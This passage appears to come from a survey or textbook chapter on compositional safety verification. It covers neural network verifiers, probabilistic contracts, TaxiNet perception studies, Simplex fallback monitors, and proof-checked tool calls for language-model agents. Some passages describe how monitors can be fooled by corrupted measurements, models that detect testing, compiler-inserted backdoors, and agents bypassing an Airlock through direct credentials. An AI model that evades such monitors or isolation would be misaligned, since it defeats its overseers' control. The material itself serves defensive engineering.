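If $g$ is below 1, an error that starts at zero never exceeds $d/(1-g)$, which is 5 when $d=1$ and $g=0.8$. If $g$ is 1.1 instead, the bound on the error passes 1,100 after 50 trips. The actual error may be much smaller, but the contracts no longer guarantee anything useful.

Control theorists call results of this kind *small-gain theorems*. In *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026) note that safe subsystems do not always make a safe whole, and they prove a small-gain theorem for safety. They give each safety requirement a margin that is negative when the requirement is violated. Roughly, their theorem requires any shortfall to shrink as it passes around every loop of requirements that affect each other.

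The theorem has been applied to robots that move away from obstacles and from each other when they get too close. A robot avoiding another may move towards a wall, and avoiding the wall may send it back towards the other robot. The theorem gives conditions under which these reactions die down. It concerns only behaviour near the safety limits, so it suits controllers that do nothing until robots are close together. Rushby's numbered failure levels prevent this domino effect in a similar way, by requiring that failures never get worse as they spread.

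Engineers cannot easily calculate such gains for language-model agents, because the error in a false statement cannot be measured in units such as metres. Researchers have instead measured how errors spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a small error in the instructions of the first agent in a team. When the agents worked in a chain, they adopted the error one after another.

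*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. Teams of agents that worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. A central coordinator that checked the agents' work reduced this factor to 4.4, which is still far above 1. These are measurements on particular tasks, so they do not provide the upper limits that a proof would need.

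### Filters, votes and fallback controllers

A filter can lower a component's gain. If the car calculates the closing speed over two seconds instead of half a second, errors in the distance estimates can change the result by at most 1 metre per second instead of 4. But the calculation then relies on older information. If the car in front brakes so hard that the closing speed rises by 6 metres per second every second, the two-second average lags by 6 metres per second, compared with 1.5 for the half-second average. The filter therefore raises the worst total error from 5.5 to 7 metres per second during hard braking, although it reduces the error when the closing speed is steady.

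Voting works best when components fail independently. If three models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. Three copies of the same model with the same input may all be wrong together, and then voting doesn't help. The backup unit on Ariane 501 failed in this way. Kim and colleagues say that voting can correct agents' errors on tasks with a single answer, but that in longer tasks the agents act on increasingly different information and their errors accumulate.

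A check that finds an error helps only if something acts on the result. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically entered after about a fifth of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, and none of the responses removed the error. The study included only failed runs, so it cannot show how often such checks succeed. Returning the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough to recover in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

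A *fallback controller* can improve availability because the system can keep running when the monitor detects a problem. The monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers can verify, or to a person such as the aircraft's pilot. The proof then has to show that the handover always happens early enough.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle needs 40 metres to stop if it can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. If the monitor takes half a second to detect the danger and switch controllers, the car travels another 10 metres. A 1-metre error in the measured distance brings the total to 51 metres. If the monitor starts to react only when the obstacle is 45 metres away, the car will crash, even if the fallback controller brakes perfectly.

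*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify a response and a deadline for every condition they monitor. It also suggests treating frequent interventions as a warning. If the fallback takes over every few minutes, the safety margins may be shrinking even if it succeeds each time.

The monitor's measurements can be wrong too. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) points out that existing guarantees for fallback controllers assume that the monitor's errors are zero or random. An attacker who controls the measurements, or a fault shared with the main controller, can violate both assumptions. If the monitor gets its distance from the same camera model as the main controller, and the model estimates 60 metres when the obstacle is 30 metres away, the fallback will not take over in time. To rule this out, engineers need a limit on the monitor's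 measurement error that does not depend on the model they are trying to contain.

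## Can the model be shown to keep its side of the contract?

A compositional proof usually depends on one claim about the model itself, that its output meets the contract for every input it may receive. Engineers can try to prove this claim from the network's weights, or run tests to estimate how often the output meets the contract. They can also surround the model with software that enforces the contract whatever the model does.

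### What a neural network verifier proves

A neural network computes a function $f$ that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of a picture, into output numbers. A *neural network verifier* takes the network, a set $X$ of inputs and a condition $\psi$ on the outputs, and tries to prove that

$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad \psi(f(x)).$$

If verification succeeds, the condition holds even for inputs that nobody has tested. If the condition is false, a good verifier finds a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output violates the condition.

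*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of why this is hard. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the next adds the results, so the output is $2x_1$ and lies between −2 and 2. The method that needs the least computation works out a range for each number separately. This gives a range of −2 to 2 for both $y_1$ and $y_2$, and therefore −4 to 4 for their sum. The method therefore cannot prove that the output is at most 3, although this is true.

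Better methods track how each number depends on the original inputs. Verifiers can also split the inputs into smaller regions. Halving both ranges in the example gives four regions, and in each one even the fastest method shows that the output is at most 3. But halving the ranges of 100 inputs gives $2^{100}$ regions. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0 and leave others unchanged, checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every such network.

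In practice, graphics card memory often runs out first. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work across two cards. One method halved peak memory but gave much looser ranges for deeper networks. Another gave exactly the same ranges as a single card and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks.

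Developers compare neural network verifiers in an annual competition, on machines with graphics cards of at most 24 gigabytes of memory. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, though the organisers usually do not know the correct answer in advance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem.

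They also describe a gap between the proof and the running network. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round after each calculation, so a result close to the limit can change from safe to unsafe depending on the software that runs the network. Engineers can leave a margin for rounding, but they also have to trust the compiler, which translates the network into a program. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor after the proof is complete.

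### Splitting the network into parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning can also help inside the network. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, present CoVeNN, a tool that cuts a network into consecutive parts and has an existing verifier analyse them one at a time. For two parts $N_1$ and $N_2$, an input condition $A$ and an output condition $G$, the rule is

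$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, N_1\, \langle I\rangle \qquad \langle I\rangle\, N_2\, \langle G\rangle}{\langle A\rangle\, N_2 \circ N_1\, \langle G\rangle}$$

where $I$ is a condition on the numbers that pass from the first part to the second. Data flow in only one direction, so the circular reasoning needed for control loops does not arise.

The difficulty is to find a suitable $I$. If it is too narrow, the first part violates it, and if it is too wide, the second part cannot guarantee $G$. In an example by Duong and colleagues, the whole network must ensure that its first output is larger than its second. Two numbers $a$ and $b$ cross the cut. CoVeNN finds their ranges in four steps:

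1. **Start wide.** The verifier proves that $a$ lies between −5 and 5 and $b$ between −10 and 10. The second part cannot guarantee $G$ for such wide ranges.
2. **Sample.** A search for extreme values finds only values of $a$ between −2 and 2 and values of $b$ between −4 and 4. The search may have missed more extreme ones, so these ranges are probably too narrow.
3. **Guess in between.** CoVeNN proposes −3 to 3 for $a$ and −5 to 5 for $b$, and asks the verifier to prove it.
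4. **Repair the guess.** The proof fails, but the verifier can show that $a$ exceeds its proposed range by at most 1 and $b$ by at most 2. The ranges −4 to 4 and −7 to 7 are therefore proved, and they are narrow enough for the second part to guarantee $G$.

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks, with 20 properties for each. Four of the networks classified images, and three compressed and reconstructed their inputs. The networks had between 10,000 and 706,000 parameters and up to 110 layers. Each verification attempt could take up to an hour on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

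| Method | Properties proved, out of 140 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN on the whole network | 11 |
| NeuralSAT on the whole network | 14 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, without repairing guesses | 45 |
| CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |

CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many properties as the better of the two whole-network verifiers. On the largest network, where neither of those verifiers proved any properties, CoVeNN split the network into three parts and proved 13 of the 20. For 42 of the 140 properties, no tool could reach an answer, so some of these may be false.

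The method loses information at every cut because it passes on a range for each number but not how the numbers are related. If CoVeNN cut Vorobyov and Ilyushin's small network between its two layers, it could never prove that the output is at most 3. The ranges from −2 to 2 for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are as narrow as possible, and they still allow a sum of 4. CoVeNN would have to leave that network whole or pass on a more detailed condition.

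These networks are tiny compared with language models. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* puts the practical limit for verifiers at roughly ten million parameters and describes all contemporary language models as effectively unverifiable. The limit is only rough, since Ladner and colleagues list a competition benchmark based on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But a language model with a trillion parameters has about 1.4 million times as many as the largest network in the CoVeNN experiments. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) analyses how a model's text develops over several generation steps rather than the network's internal calculations. Someone still has to write the requirement on the text as a formula.

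### Why "correct perception" has no formula

A larger graphics card would not solve the problem of what to prove. The properties in the CoVeNN experiments concern *local robustness*. For an image classifier, local robustness means that the network gives the same answer for a particular test image and for every image that differs from it only slightly. Duong and colleagues write this as

$$N(x) = N(x \pm p) \quad\text{for all } p \in [0,\varepsilon],$$

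where $x$ is the test image and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to any pixel. A network that always answers "centre" satisfies this perfectly. If the original answer was right, the proof shows that it stays right under small changes, but it covers only the neighbourhood of that one image.

Engineers would prefer to prove that the network's estimate is within 1 metre of the truth for every picture taken from a given position of the aircraft on the taxiway. The proof would require a mathematical definition of the set of all such pictures, including those with rain, shadows, dirt on the lens and worn paint, and nobody has one. The rules that follow from the weakest assumption for TaxiNet do not provide it, because they start from the aircraft's true position, whereas the network receives only pixels.

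Some researchers model the camera mathematically or train another network to generate images. A proof then covers the images that the camera model or network can produce. Only measurements can show whether real pictures resemble these images. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are easier to specify because their inputs are physical quantities such as distances and angles.

### Contracts that hold with a probability

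Engineers who cannot prove that a contract always holds may still be able to show that it usually does. Vin and colleagues define the probability of a contract $(A,G)$ as the chance that a randomly chosen run satisfies "if $A$ holds, then $G$ holds". The runs come from a specified distribution of conditions, such as weather and traffic.

Tests cannot reveal this probability exactly, so they give a lower bound $p$ together with a confidence $c$. At 99 per cent confidence, the procedure produces a bound that is too high at most 1 per cent of the time. If all $n$ independent tests succeed, the bound is

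$$p = (1-c)^{1/n}.$$

A thousand tests without a failure show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the contract holds in at least 99.5 per cent of runs. To show with the same confidence that it fails at most once in a million runs, engineers would need about 4.6 million tests without a failure.

This definition counts runs in which the assumption is false as successes. A contract that assumes dry roads would therefore score well if most of the tests took place in rain. Engineers need to check separately how often the assumption holds.

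Combining probabilistic contracts weakens them. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, both hold together with a probability of at least

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1,$$

because in the worst case they never fail at the same time. Two contracts at 99 per cent give 98 per cent. A hundred such contracts give a lower bound of zero, so a large system needs components that are far more reliable than the system as a whole has to be.

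### From error counts to system failures

A network's error rate alone isn't enough to work out how often the whole system fails, because some errors are harmless. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, the 2023 study of TaxiNet, connected the two with a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often the network gives each answer in each true situation. The researchers used 11,108 labelled images. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network estimated "straight" 67.5 per cent of the time, "left" 30.4 per cent and "right" 2.1 per cent.

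They then replaced the camera and the network with a random component that makes errors at these rates. They connected it to models of the controller and the aircraft, and used a program called PRISM to calculate the probability of breaking a safety limit within a given number of steps. This took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The calculation depends on the number of different estimates, not on the size of the network, so it would work equally well for a network with billions of parameters.

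The error rates are estimates from a sample. When the researchers used confidence intervals to account for this, they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 398 images taken from the far left of the taxiway produced an estimate on the right. That result is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.7 per cent, and mistaking one side for the other is among the most dangerous errors.

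Averages over all images can hide an even larger problem. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, from April 2025, divided the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The researchers made a separate confusion matrix for each condition and analysed runs with two 20-step periods. They assumed the aircraft was at least 90 per cent likely to start near the centre line, pointing roughly straight ahead.

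| Conditions | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The single matrix overstates the system's danger by a factor of ten in good light and greatly understates it in the dark.

An operator rarely knows in advance how the light will change. The researchers therefore looked for an *invariant precondition*, a condition on the aircraft's likely positions that is true at the start of a period and is true again at the end, provided that no failure has occurred. If the probability of failure in any one period is at most $\varepsilon$ whenever this condition holds at the start, then the probability of failure over $k$ periods is at most

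$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k,$$

whatever the order of bright and dark. This is a compositional proof over time, in which each period guarantees what the next one assumes.

For arbitrary sequences of light and dark periods, the researchers found a suitable condition with $\varepsilon = 0.306$. The bound on the probability of failure then reaches 52 per cent after two periods and 84 per cent after five. With bright periods only, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ was enough, and the bound is about 5 per cent after five periods. In a second case study, an idealised racing car never failed on straight sections from suitable starting positions, so the bound stayed at zero for a straight track of any length. The researchers advise readers to take the high probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified.

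### Proofs, tests and assumptions in one argument

Vin and colleagues' tool, ScenicProver, lets engineers use different kinds of evidence for different components. They can supply a proof in Lean, run tests in a simulator, or enter an assumption with a probability and a confidence. The tool combines the evidence and produces a written argument that shows which evidence supports each conclusion.

Their main example is the emergency braking system with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The manufacturers' guarantees for the radar and laser both apply in 35 per cent of the simulated conditions. A proof about the median of the three estimates covers these conditions, so the researchers could spend all their simulation time on the other 65 per cent. They proved in Lean that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short, but assumed that full braking slows the car by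 a given amount with at least 99 per cent probability.

After eight hours of simulation, the combined argument showed with 99.8 per cent confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 per cent. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, the same amount of testing gave a lower bound of 91.55 per cent. The combined argument had already reached 93.27 per cent after 15 minutes.

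The improvement comes from using knowledge that ordinary testing does not use, but the result still allows a failure in about one run in 18. More perception tests could not raise the bound above 99 per cent, because of the assumption about the brakes. The simulated sensors are also very simple. The camera, for instance, receives the true distance and adds a small random error. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work, and they assume that the pieces of evidence are statistically independent.

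### When operation differs from the tests

Every statistical guarantee depends on the test conditions. An engineer who had only bright images of the taxiway could correctly calculate a 3 per cent risk of failure for bright conditions and still miss the 55 per cent risk in the dark. Collecting more bright images would make the engineer more confident in the 3 per cent figure but would not reveal the higher risk.

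Monitoring can help when engineers know what might change. For example, a light meter could make the aircraft stop at dusk, and the contract could then assume bright conditions. The two TaxiNet studies cannot account for changes that nobody anticipated, because they assume that the test images for each condition are representative of operation.

Errors may also depend on each other. Both TaxiNet studies draw each estimate at random from the confusion matrix, regardless of whether the previous estimate was wrong. If a network is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, all five estimates will be wrong in one out of 100,000 sequences of five. But if most errors come from glare that lasts several seconds, five errors in a row may be nearly as common as one. Such a series can take the aircraft off the taxiway even if a single error would be harmless.

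An adversary can make a low error rate irrelevant. Suppose one image in a million makes the network confuse left and right. Ten thousand random tests would have a 99 per cent chance of missing every such image, but an attacker who finds one can show it to the camera on every approach. A model that detects when it is being tested raises a similar problem, because its behaviour in tests is not a random sample of its behaviour in operation.

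Proofs have an advantage here because they cover every input in the set $X$, including any that an attacker might choose. But the attacker can also choose inputs outside $X$. For example, a proof of local robustness may cover every change of up to 1 per cent in the brightness of each pixel, but the attacker could paint a second line on the taxiway.

### Enforcing the contract with Simplex

Engineers can avoid both problems by not relying on the model to keep the contract. The *Simplex* arrangement relies instead on a verified fallback controller. At regular intervals, a monitor either lets the model continue or switches to the fallback. Vin and colleagues mention Simplex among the techniques for detecting and correcting invalid behaviour during operation, and cite a 1998 paper that proposed it for upgrading control software while a system is running.

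Let $R$ be the set of *recoverable* states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe. Engineers have to prove three things:

- The system starts in $R$.
- From every state in $R$, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it is in control.
- If the monitor lets the model continue, the system stays safe and is in $R$ at the next check, whatever the model does in the meantime.

Safety then follows by induction. At every check the system is in $R$. Either the monitor lets the model continue, and the system will be in $R$ at the next check too, or the fallback takes over in time.

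The third condition is easy to get wrong. The earlier example of a car that needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second allowed for the monitor's delay, but not for the model accelerating during that delay. Suppose the monitor checks every half second, and the model can accelerate the car by up to 3 metres per second every second. By the next check, the car may have travelled 10.4 metres and reached 21.5 metres per second, from which it needs 46.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore intervene if the obstacle is less than 56.6 metres away, rather than 50.

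Similar conditions apply when control passes between two learned controllers. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) trained a separate small network for each of five kinds of track segment and tested them on a simulated racing car. Their first condition, *mode safety*, requires each controller to bring the car safely from a starting region to a finishing region within a limited time. The second, *switching safety*, requires every finishing region to lead into the starting region of whichever segment comes next. If both conditions hold, the car can complete any track built from these segments.

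Another network chooses the controller from laser measurements of the walls, and it may choose wrongly. For example, before a sharp bend comes into range, the measurements look the same as on a straight section. Ivanov and colleagues therefore had to verify the controllers together with the network that chooses between them. Switching must also be verified in a system with a Simplex monitor. If engineers want the model to resume control after the fallback has taken over, they must show that the fallback brings the system back to a state that the monitor accepts, because otherwise the fallback may stay in control forever.

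A run-time check based on the model's own behaviour usually cannot provide such a proof. The 2023 TaxiNet study added a check that looks for patterns of activity inside the network that are associated with errors. It accepted 82.1 per cent of the images, and the network estimated the heading correctly for 76 per cent of these, compared with 70 per cent of all images. If several images in a row fail the check, the aircraft can abort or enter a fail-safe state. This reduces the probability of failure, but about a quarter of the accepted headings are still wrong, so the check does not establish the third condition.

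Simplex works best when the monitor can measure what it needs to without relying on the model, as it can in the tank but not on the taxiway. The guarantee also depends on how accurate those measurements are. For Vin and colleagues' braking controller, the Lean proof covers every command that the unverified controller might send, but the guarantee for the whole car is only 94.59 per cent, mainly because the measured distance may be wrong.

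Enforcement therefore requires proofs about the sensors, the monitor and the fallback instead of the model. These are often simpler than the model and change less frequently. Proof-checked tool calls for language-model agents use the same idea.

| Approach | What it proves | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network verification | The output condition holds for every input in a defined set | The set includes all inputs that occur in operation, and the running network matches the verified one | Large amounts of memory and time even for small networks, and a new proof after retraining |
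| Statistical testing | The contract holds with at least a stated probability, at a stated confidence | Operation resembles the tests, the samples are independent, and nobody chooses inputs to cause failures | Many labelled images or simulations, and new tests after retraining |
| Simplex | The system stays safe whatever the model outputs | The sensors are accurate enough, the monitor and fallback work in time, and the model cannot bypass them | A verified fallback, wide safety margins, and worse performance whenever the fallback is in control |

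## Can a language-model agent's actions be held to a contract whatever the agent does?

A Simplex monitor in a car can compare a measured distance with a threshold. Such a test is harder to write for a language-model agent that books hotels, sends documents and pays bills, because the safety of one payment depends on earlier payments and on fees that arrive later. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) leaves the difficult reasoning to the agent, which must supply with every tool call a mathematical proof that the call keeps a set of agreed clauses true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

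A computer can check a proof even if finding it took a long search. Necula used this separation between finding and checking proofs in 1997 for *proof-carrying code*, programs that come with a proof of their own safety. The Airlock never examines how the agent reasons, so it doesn't matter whether the agent is confused, badly trained or working for somebody else.

Ciliberto and colleagues use "contract" for the whole agreement between two parties, including the deadline and the fee. In a contract $(A, G)$, the clauses of such an agreement would belong to the guarantee $G$. The assumption $A$ concerns the Airlock, the tools and the outside services, but not the agent's competence or intentions.

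### One booking, step by step

In their running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Three clauses must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- Only the consulate receives the passport.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula defines a good hotel, so the parties choose a language model and a prompt in advance and agree to accept the model's ratings. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. The agent now tries to book Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, for the first night.

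1. **Request.** The agent asks for a booking of up to 900 euros and attaches a proof written in Lean.
2. **Statement.** The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to show. It uses the clauses, the information visible to the agent, and a *tool model*, which describes every state that could arise during a booking. If the agent could choose the statement, it might prove something easier.
3. **Check.** The agent has committed nothing so far, so the total stays at or below 900 euros in all these states. The rating is high enough, and nobody new receives the passport. Lean accepts the proof.
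4. **Execution.** The Airlock makes the booking and tells the agent that it has now committed 900 euros.

If the proof had been wrong, nothing would have run, and the agent would have received an error message. The agent cannot book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, because the hotel's rating is 5. Asking for a second opinion would not let the agent book it, because the Airlock returns the recorded rating.

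In symbols, let $v$ be what the agent can see, let $C(s)$ mean that state $s$ satisfies the clauses, and let $D(s,s')$ mean that the tool model allows state $s'$ during a call that starts in $s$. The agent must prove that every active state $s$ with $\mathrm{View}(s)=v$ and $C(s)$ satisfies

$$\exists s'\; D(s,s') \quad\text{and}\quad \forall s'\,\bigl(D(s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\bigr).$$

The first half excludes calls that the tool model does not cover. Without it, such a call would pass automatically, because it would have no listed effect that could break a clause. The second half requires every possible effect of a call to respect the clauses, even if the agent cannot tell which state the system is in.

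This is the weakest assumption on a single call, given the tool models and what the agent can see. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any rule based on the same information must reject every call that fails this test, or it will permit an unsafe one. A simpler rule will often reject safe calls too. For example, a limit of 600 euros per night protects the family's budget, but it forbids one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which cost only 1,900 in total. The clip on the tank could compute its weakest assumption with a short formula, but for some agreements no program can decide in general whether the statement is true, so each call needs its own proof.

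### What happens while the agent is thinking

The state may change while the agent is writing its proof. During this time the Airlock repeatedly runs a *control step*, which reads the state and then waits, corrects something or ends the agreement. The agent declares how many control steps may pass before its call runs, and its proof must cover everything that could change during them.

The control step does the job of the fallback controller in Simplex, and it needs enough margin to act before a limit is broken. Suppose a company limits an agent's cloud computing bill to 100 euros. The running jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute and take up to 5 minutes to stop. If the only clause were "the bill is at most 100", the agent could let the bill reach 99, too late to stop the jobs within the limit. The clause must therefore keep 10 euros in reserve for the shutdown. If the control step waits one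 minute at a time, it has to start stopping the jobs once the bill exceeds 88 euros, because the next minute could cost 2 euros and the shutdown another 10.

### The theorem and its seven assumptions

The main theorem states that, for every agent and every sequence of requests and proofs, the agreed protection holds in the real world at every instant from the start of the agreement until it closes. The argument is again by induction. The Airlock starts the agreement only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every later operation, whether a tool call or a control step, keeps them true.

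The theorem guarantees that within 30 days the Airlock begins either to pay the agency or to refund the family, because this deadline is a safety property. The Airlock pays only after a proof that the agent has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, and the family cannot then withhold the money. The theorem does not guarantee that the family gets its trip, because an agent that never finds an acceptable proof never books anything.

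Everything depends on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What must be true | Who could supply evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A1: sound checking | The checker accepts a proof only if the statement is true | The checker's developers, or several independent checkers |
| A2: coverage | The tool models include every state that can occur during a call | The tools' developers and the services they use |
| A3: initialisation and control | The agreement starts in a permitted state, and the control step keeps it in one | Whoever designs the control step, through a proof checked before the start |
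| A4: execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call that the agent proved safe, once and in time | The Airlock's provider, whose running software both parties can verify |
| A5: fidelity | The records truthfully describe the world | The tools' developers, the Airlock's operator and the outside services |
| A6: adequacy | If the records are true and satisfy the clauses, the family has the protection it wants | A proof for the formal part, and the parties for the rest |
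| A7: isolation | The agent can act only through approved calls | The Airlock's provider |

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording how the parties deal with each condition that supports these assumptions. Someone may prove the condition, a named party may take responsibility for it, tests and monitoring may reduce the risk that it fails, or the parties may accept that risk. Taking responsibility for a condition is not evidence that it holds. For example, a hotel's promise of compensation helps the family afterwards but does not make its confirmation more reliable.

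### Three ways to miss a hotel fee

Coverage, fidelity and adequacy are easy to confuse. Suppose a hotel adds a fee of 50 euros to the booking for 900. The fee can undermine the guarantee in different ways:

- The records show 950 euros, but the tool model allowed for at most 900. Coverage has failed.
- The records show 900 euros, but the hotel charges 950. Fidelity has failed.
- The models and records are correct, but the budget clause counts only room prices, and the family wanted to limit everything it pays. Adequacy has failed.

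*Coverage* includes what happens during a call, even one that never finishes. It also includes changes that happen during the call but aren't caused by it, such as incoming mail or a price change. A tool model may list states that never occur. This is safe, but it makes proofs harder because the agent has to show that those states also respect the clauses. A developer can prove what the tool's own code does, but evidence about the service it calls has to come from the provider's tests, verification or commitments.

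*Fidelity* often depends on doing things in the right order. Before asking a payment provider to issue a virtual card, the Airlock writes the card's spending limit into a ledger. For each payment $j$, let $r_j$ be the amount in the ledger, $u_j$ the limit on the card and $a_j$ the amount actually charged. Then

$$a_j \le u_j \le r_j.$$

Adding up all payments shows that the total charged is at most the total in the ledger, which the budget clause limits to 2,000 euros. If the Airlock recorded each payment only when a receipt arrived, a charge could appear before its ledger entry. The ledger also covers charges that arrive after the agreement has closed, as long as nobody issues new cards. The first inequality holds only if the payment provider never allows a charge above the card's limit. The second depends on the Airlock's code and on who holds the account's credentials.

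The exact meaning of a record also matters. An authenticated confirmation proves that the booking service reported a reservation, which will always be true, but not that the hotel is still holding the room, which the hotel must ensure.

A computer can check part of *adequacy*. Once the parties have written down the protection they want, someone can prove that the clauses imply it, as the sum over the ledger does for the budget. But the parties may have written down the wrong protection. For example, if an agreement requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, the agent could book a useless trip even though every call had a correct proof. Ciliberto and colleagues propose software that finds such cases and shows them to the parties before they sign.

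### Why isolation makes the proof independent of the agent

Besides a barrier around the agent's memory, isolation here requires that nothing the agent does, apart from its approved calls, can change the world, the records or the internal state of a running tool. Even during an approved call, the tool must receive nothing from the agent except the input fixed at the start.

Ciliberto and colleagues use this to prove that anything that can happen during a call could also have happened with the agent switched off. Developers can therefore establish coverage and fidelity once, for the tool alone, and the results apply to every agent. This is a limited form of noninterference, because the agent still influences the world by choosing calls, though not once a call has begun.

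If the agent had its own password for the payment account, it could make a payment that never appears in the ledger, and fidelity would fail. The developers could include such payments in their tool models, but if the agent could spend any amount at any moment, no proof could show that a call respects the budget, and the Airlock would have to reject every call. Direct access is acceptable only if something else limits its effects, such as a payment provider that enforces the same budget.

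The Airlock's provider can run the agent in a container or a small virtual machine and keep all passwords outside. A separation kernel could give stronger evidence for part of this isolation. Many agents also depend on a model that runs on another company's servers. The check on tool calls does not cover the data an agent sends to that model, so the parties have to decide whether the company may see it.

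### Combining payments and bookings

To avoid repeating all this work for every agreement, Ciliberto and colleagues package tools, records, tool models and proofs into *capability modules*, for example one for payments and one for bookings. Each module also describes what can happen while none of its tools is running. For instance, a shop may charge a virtual card that the agent issued an hour earlier, so the payment module has to allow for such charges while it is idle.

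When the two modules run together, the model of a booking call combines the effects of the booking with those of an idle payment module. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the combined system keeps the modules' coverage and fidelity if the modules are *compatible*, meaning that each module's tool, while running, changes the other module's part of the world only in ways that the other allows for when idle. This condition resembles Jones's rely- and guarantee-conditions for programs that share memory.

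Modules that keep separate records can still be incompatible. Suppose two payment modules keep separate ledgers but draw on the same bank account, containing 1,000 euros. Each has a proof that the account can cover its own payments, assuming nobody else withdraws money. If each commits 700 euros, both ledgers are correct but the account is 400 euros short. The compatibility condition fails because a payment through either module breaks the assumption in the other's proof. The engineers would have to agree on a limit for each module's withdrawals or treat the two as one module.

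Adequacy does not carry over automatically either. If the family uses two payment providers, a clause has to limit the total across both ledgers. Adding records that connect modules requires a further check. For example, a list of completed purchases might link each payment to a room the hotel is holding. If the hotel cancels the booking, the entry becomes false even though no program has changed it.

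Ciliberto and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean but report no benchmark results. They expect automatic tools to handle routine proofs about sums and short lists. It is an open question whether agents can find the harder proofs in time, and cheaply enough for the service to be worth buying.

### Rules about the order of calls

Many companies have written procedures for their staff, such as "get approval before issuing a refund". In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) turn such rules into contracts $(A, G)$ over traces of an agent's actions. Their system, ContrAgent, uses a temporal logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The assumption $A$ might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee $G$ might require an approval before any refund and limit refunds to 42 dollars. If the agent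 proposes a refund of 50 dollars, ContrAgent blocks the call before it runs and explains why.

The conditions are simple enough for a program to check immediately, so the agent doesn't need to supply a proof. Each condition tests something like the name of a tool, the value of an argument or the number of calls so far. ContrAgent also checks for contradictory rules, and it reports whether the agent broke its guarantee or the environment broke the assumption.

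The theorem shows only that, if the assumption holds and the guarantee is a safety property, checking the calls one by one gives the same verdict as checking the complete record afterwards. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but it does not ensure that the record matches what the tools did. If a refund tool pays 50 dollars when the agent asks for 42, the record still satisfies the contract. In the terms of the travel example, Xiao and colleagues leave coverage, fidelity and adequacy to whoever writes the rules and supplies the tools. Their program may also detect a violation later than the earliest possible point, because it uses a faster method than the one in their definition.

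A rule that every refund must "eventually" be followed by a confirmation is a liveness requirement, so no individual call breaks it. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the confirmation is still missing.

### Keeping an approval intact

In larger systems, an approved request may pass through several programs before it takes effect. A gateway might approve a payment to "merchant 9", and another program might then replace that name with a bank account number. A digital signature can prove which program made the replacement, but not that the account belongs to merchant 9.

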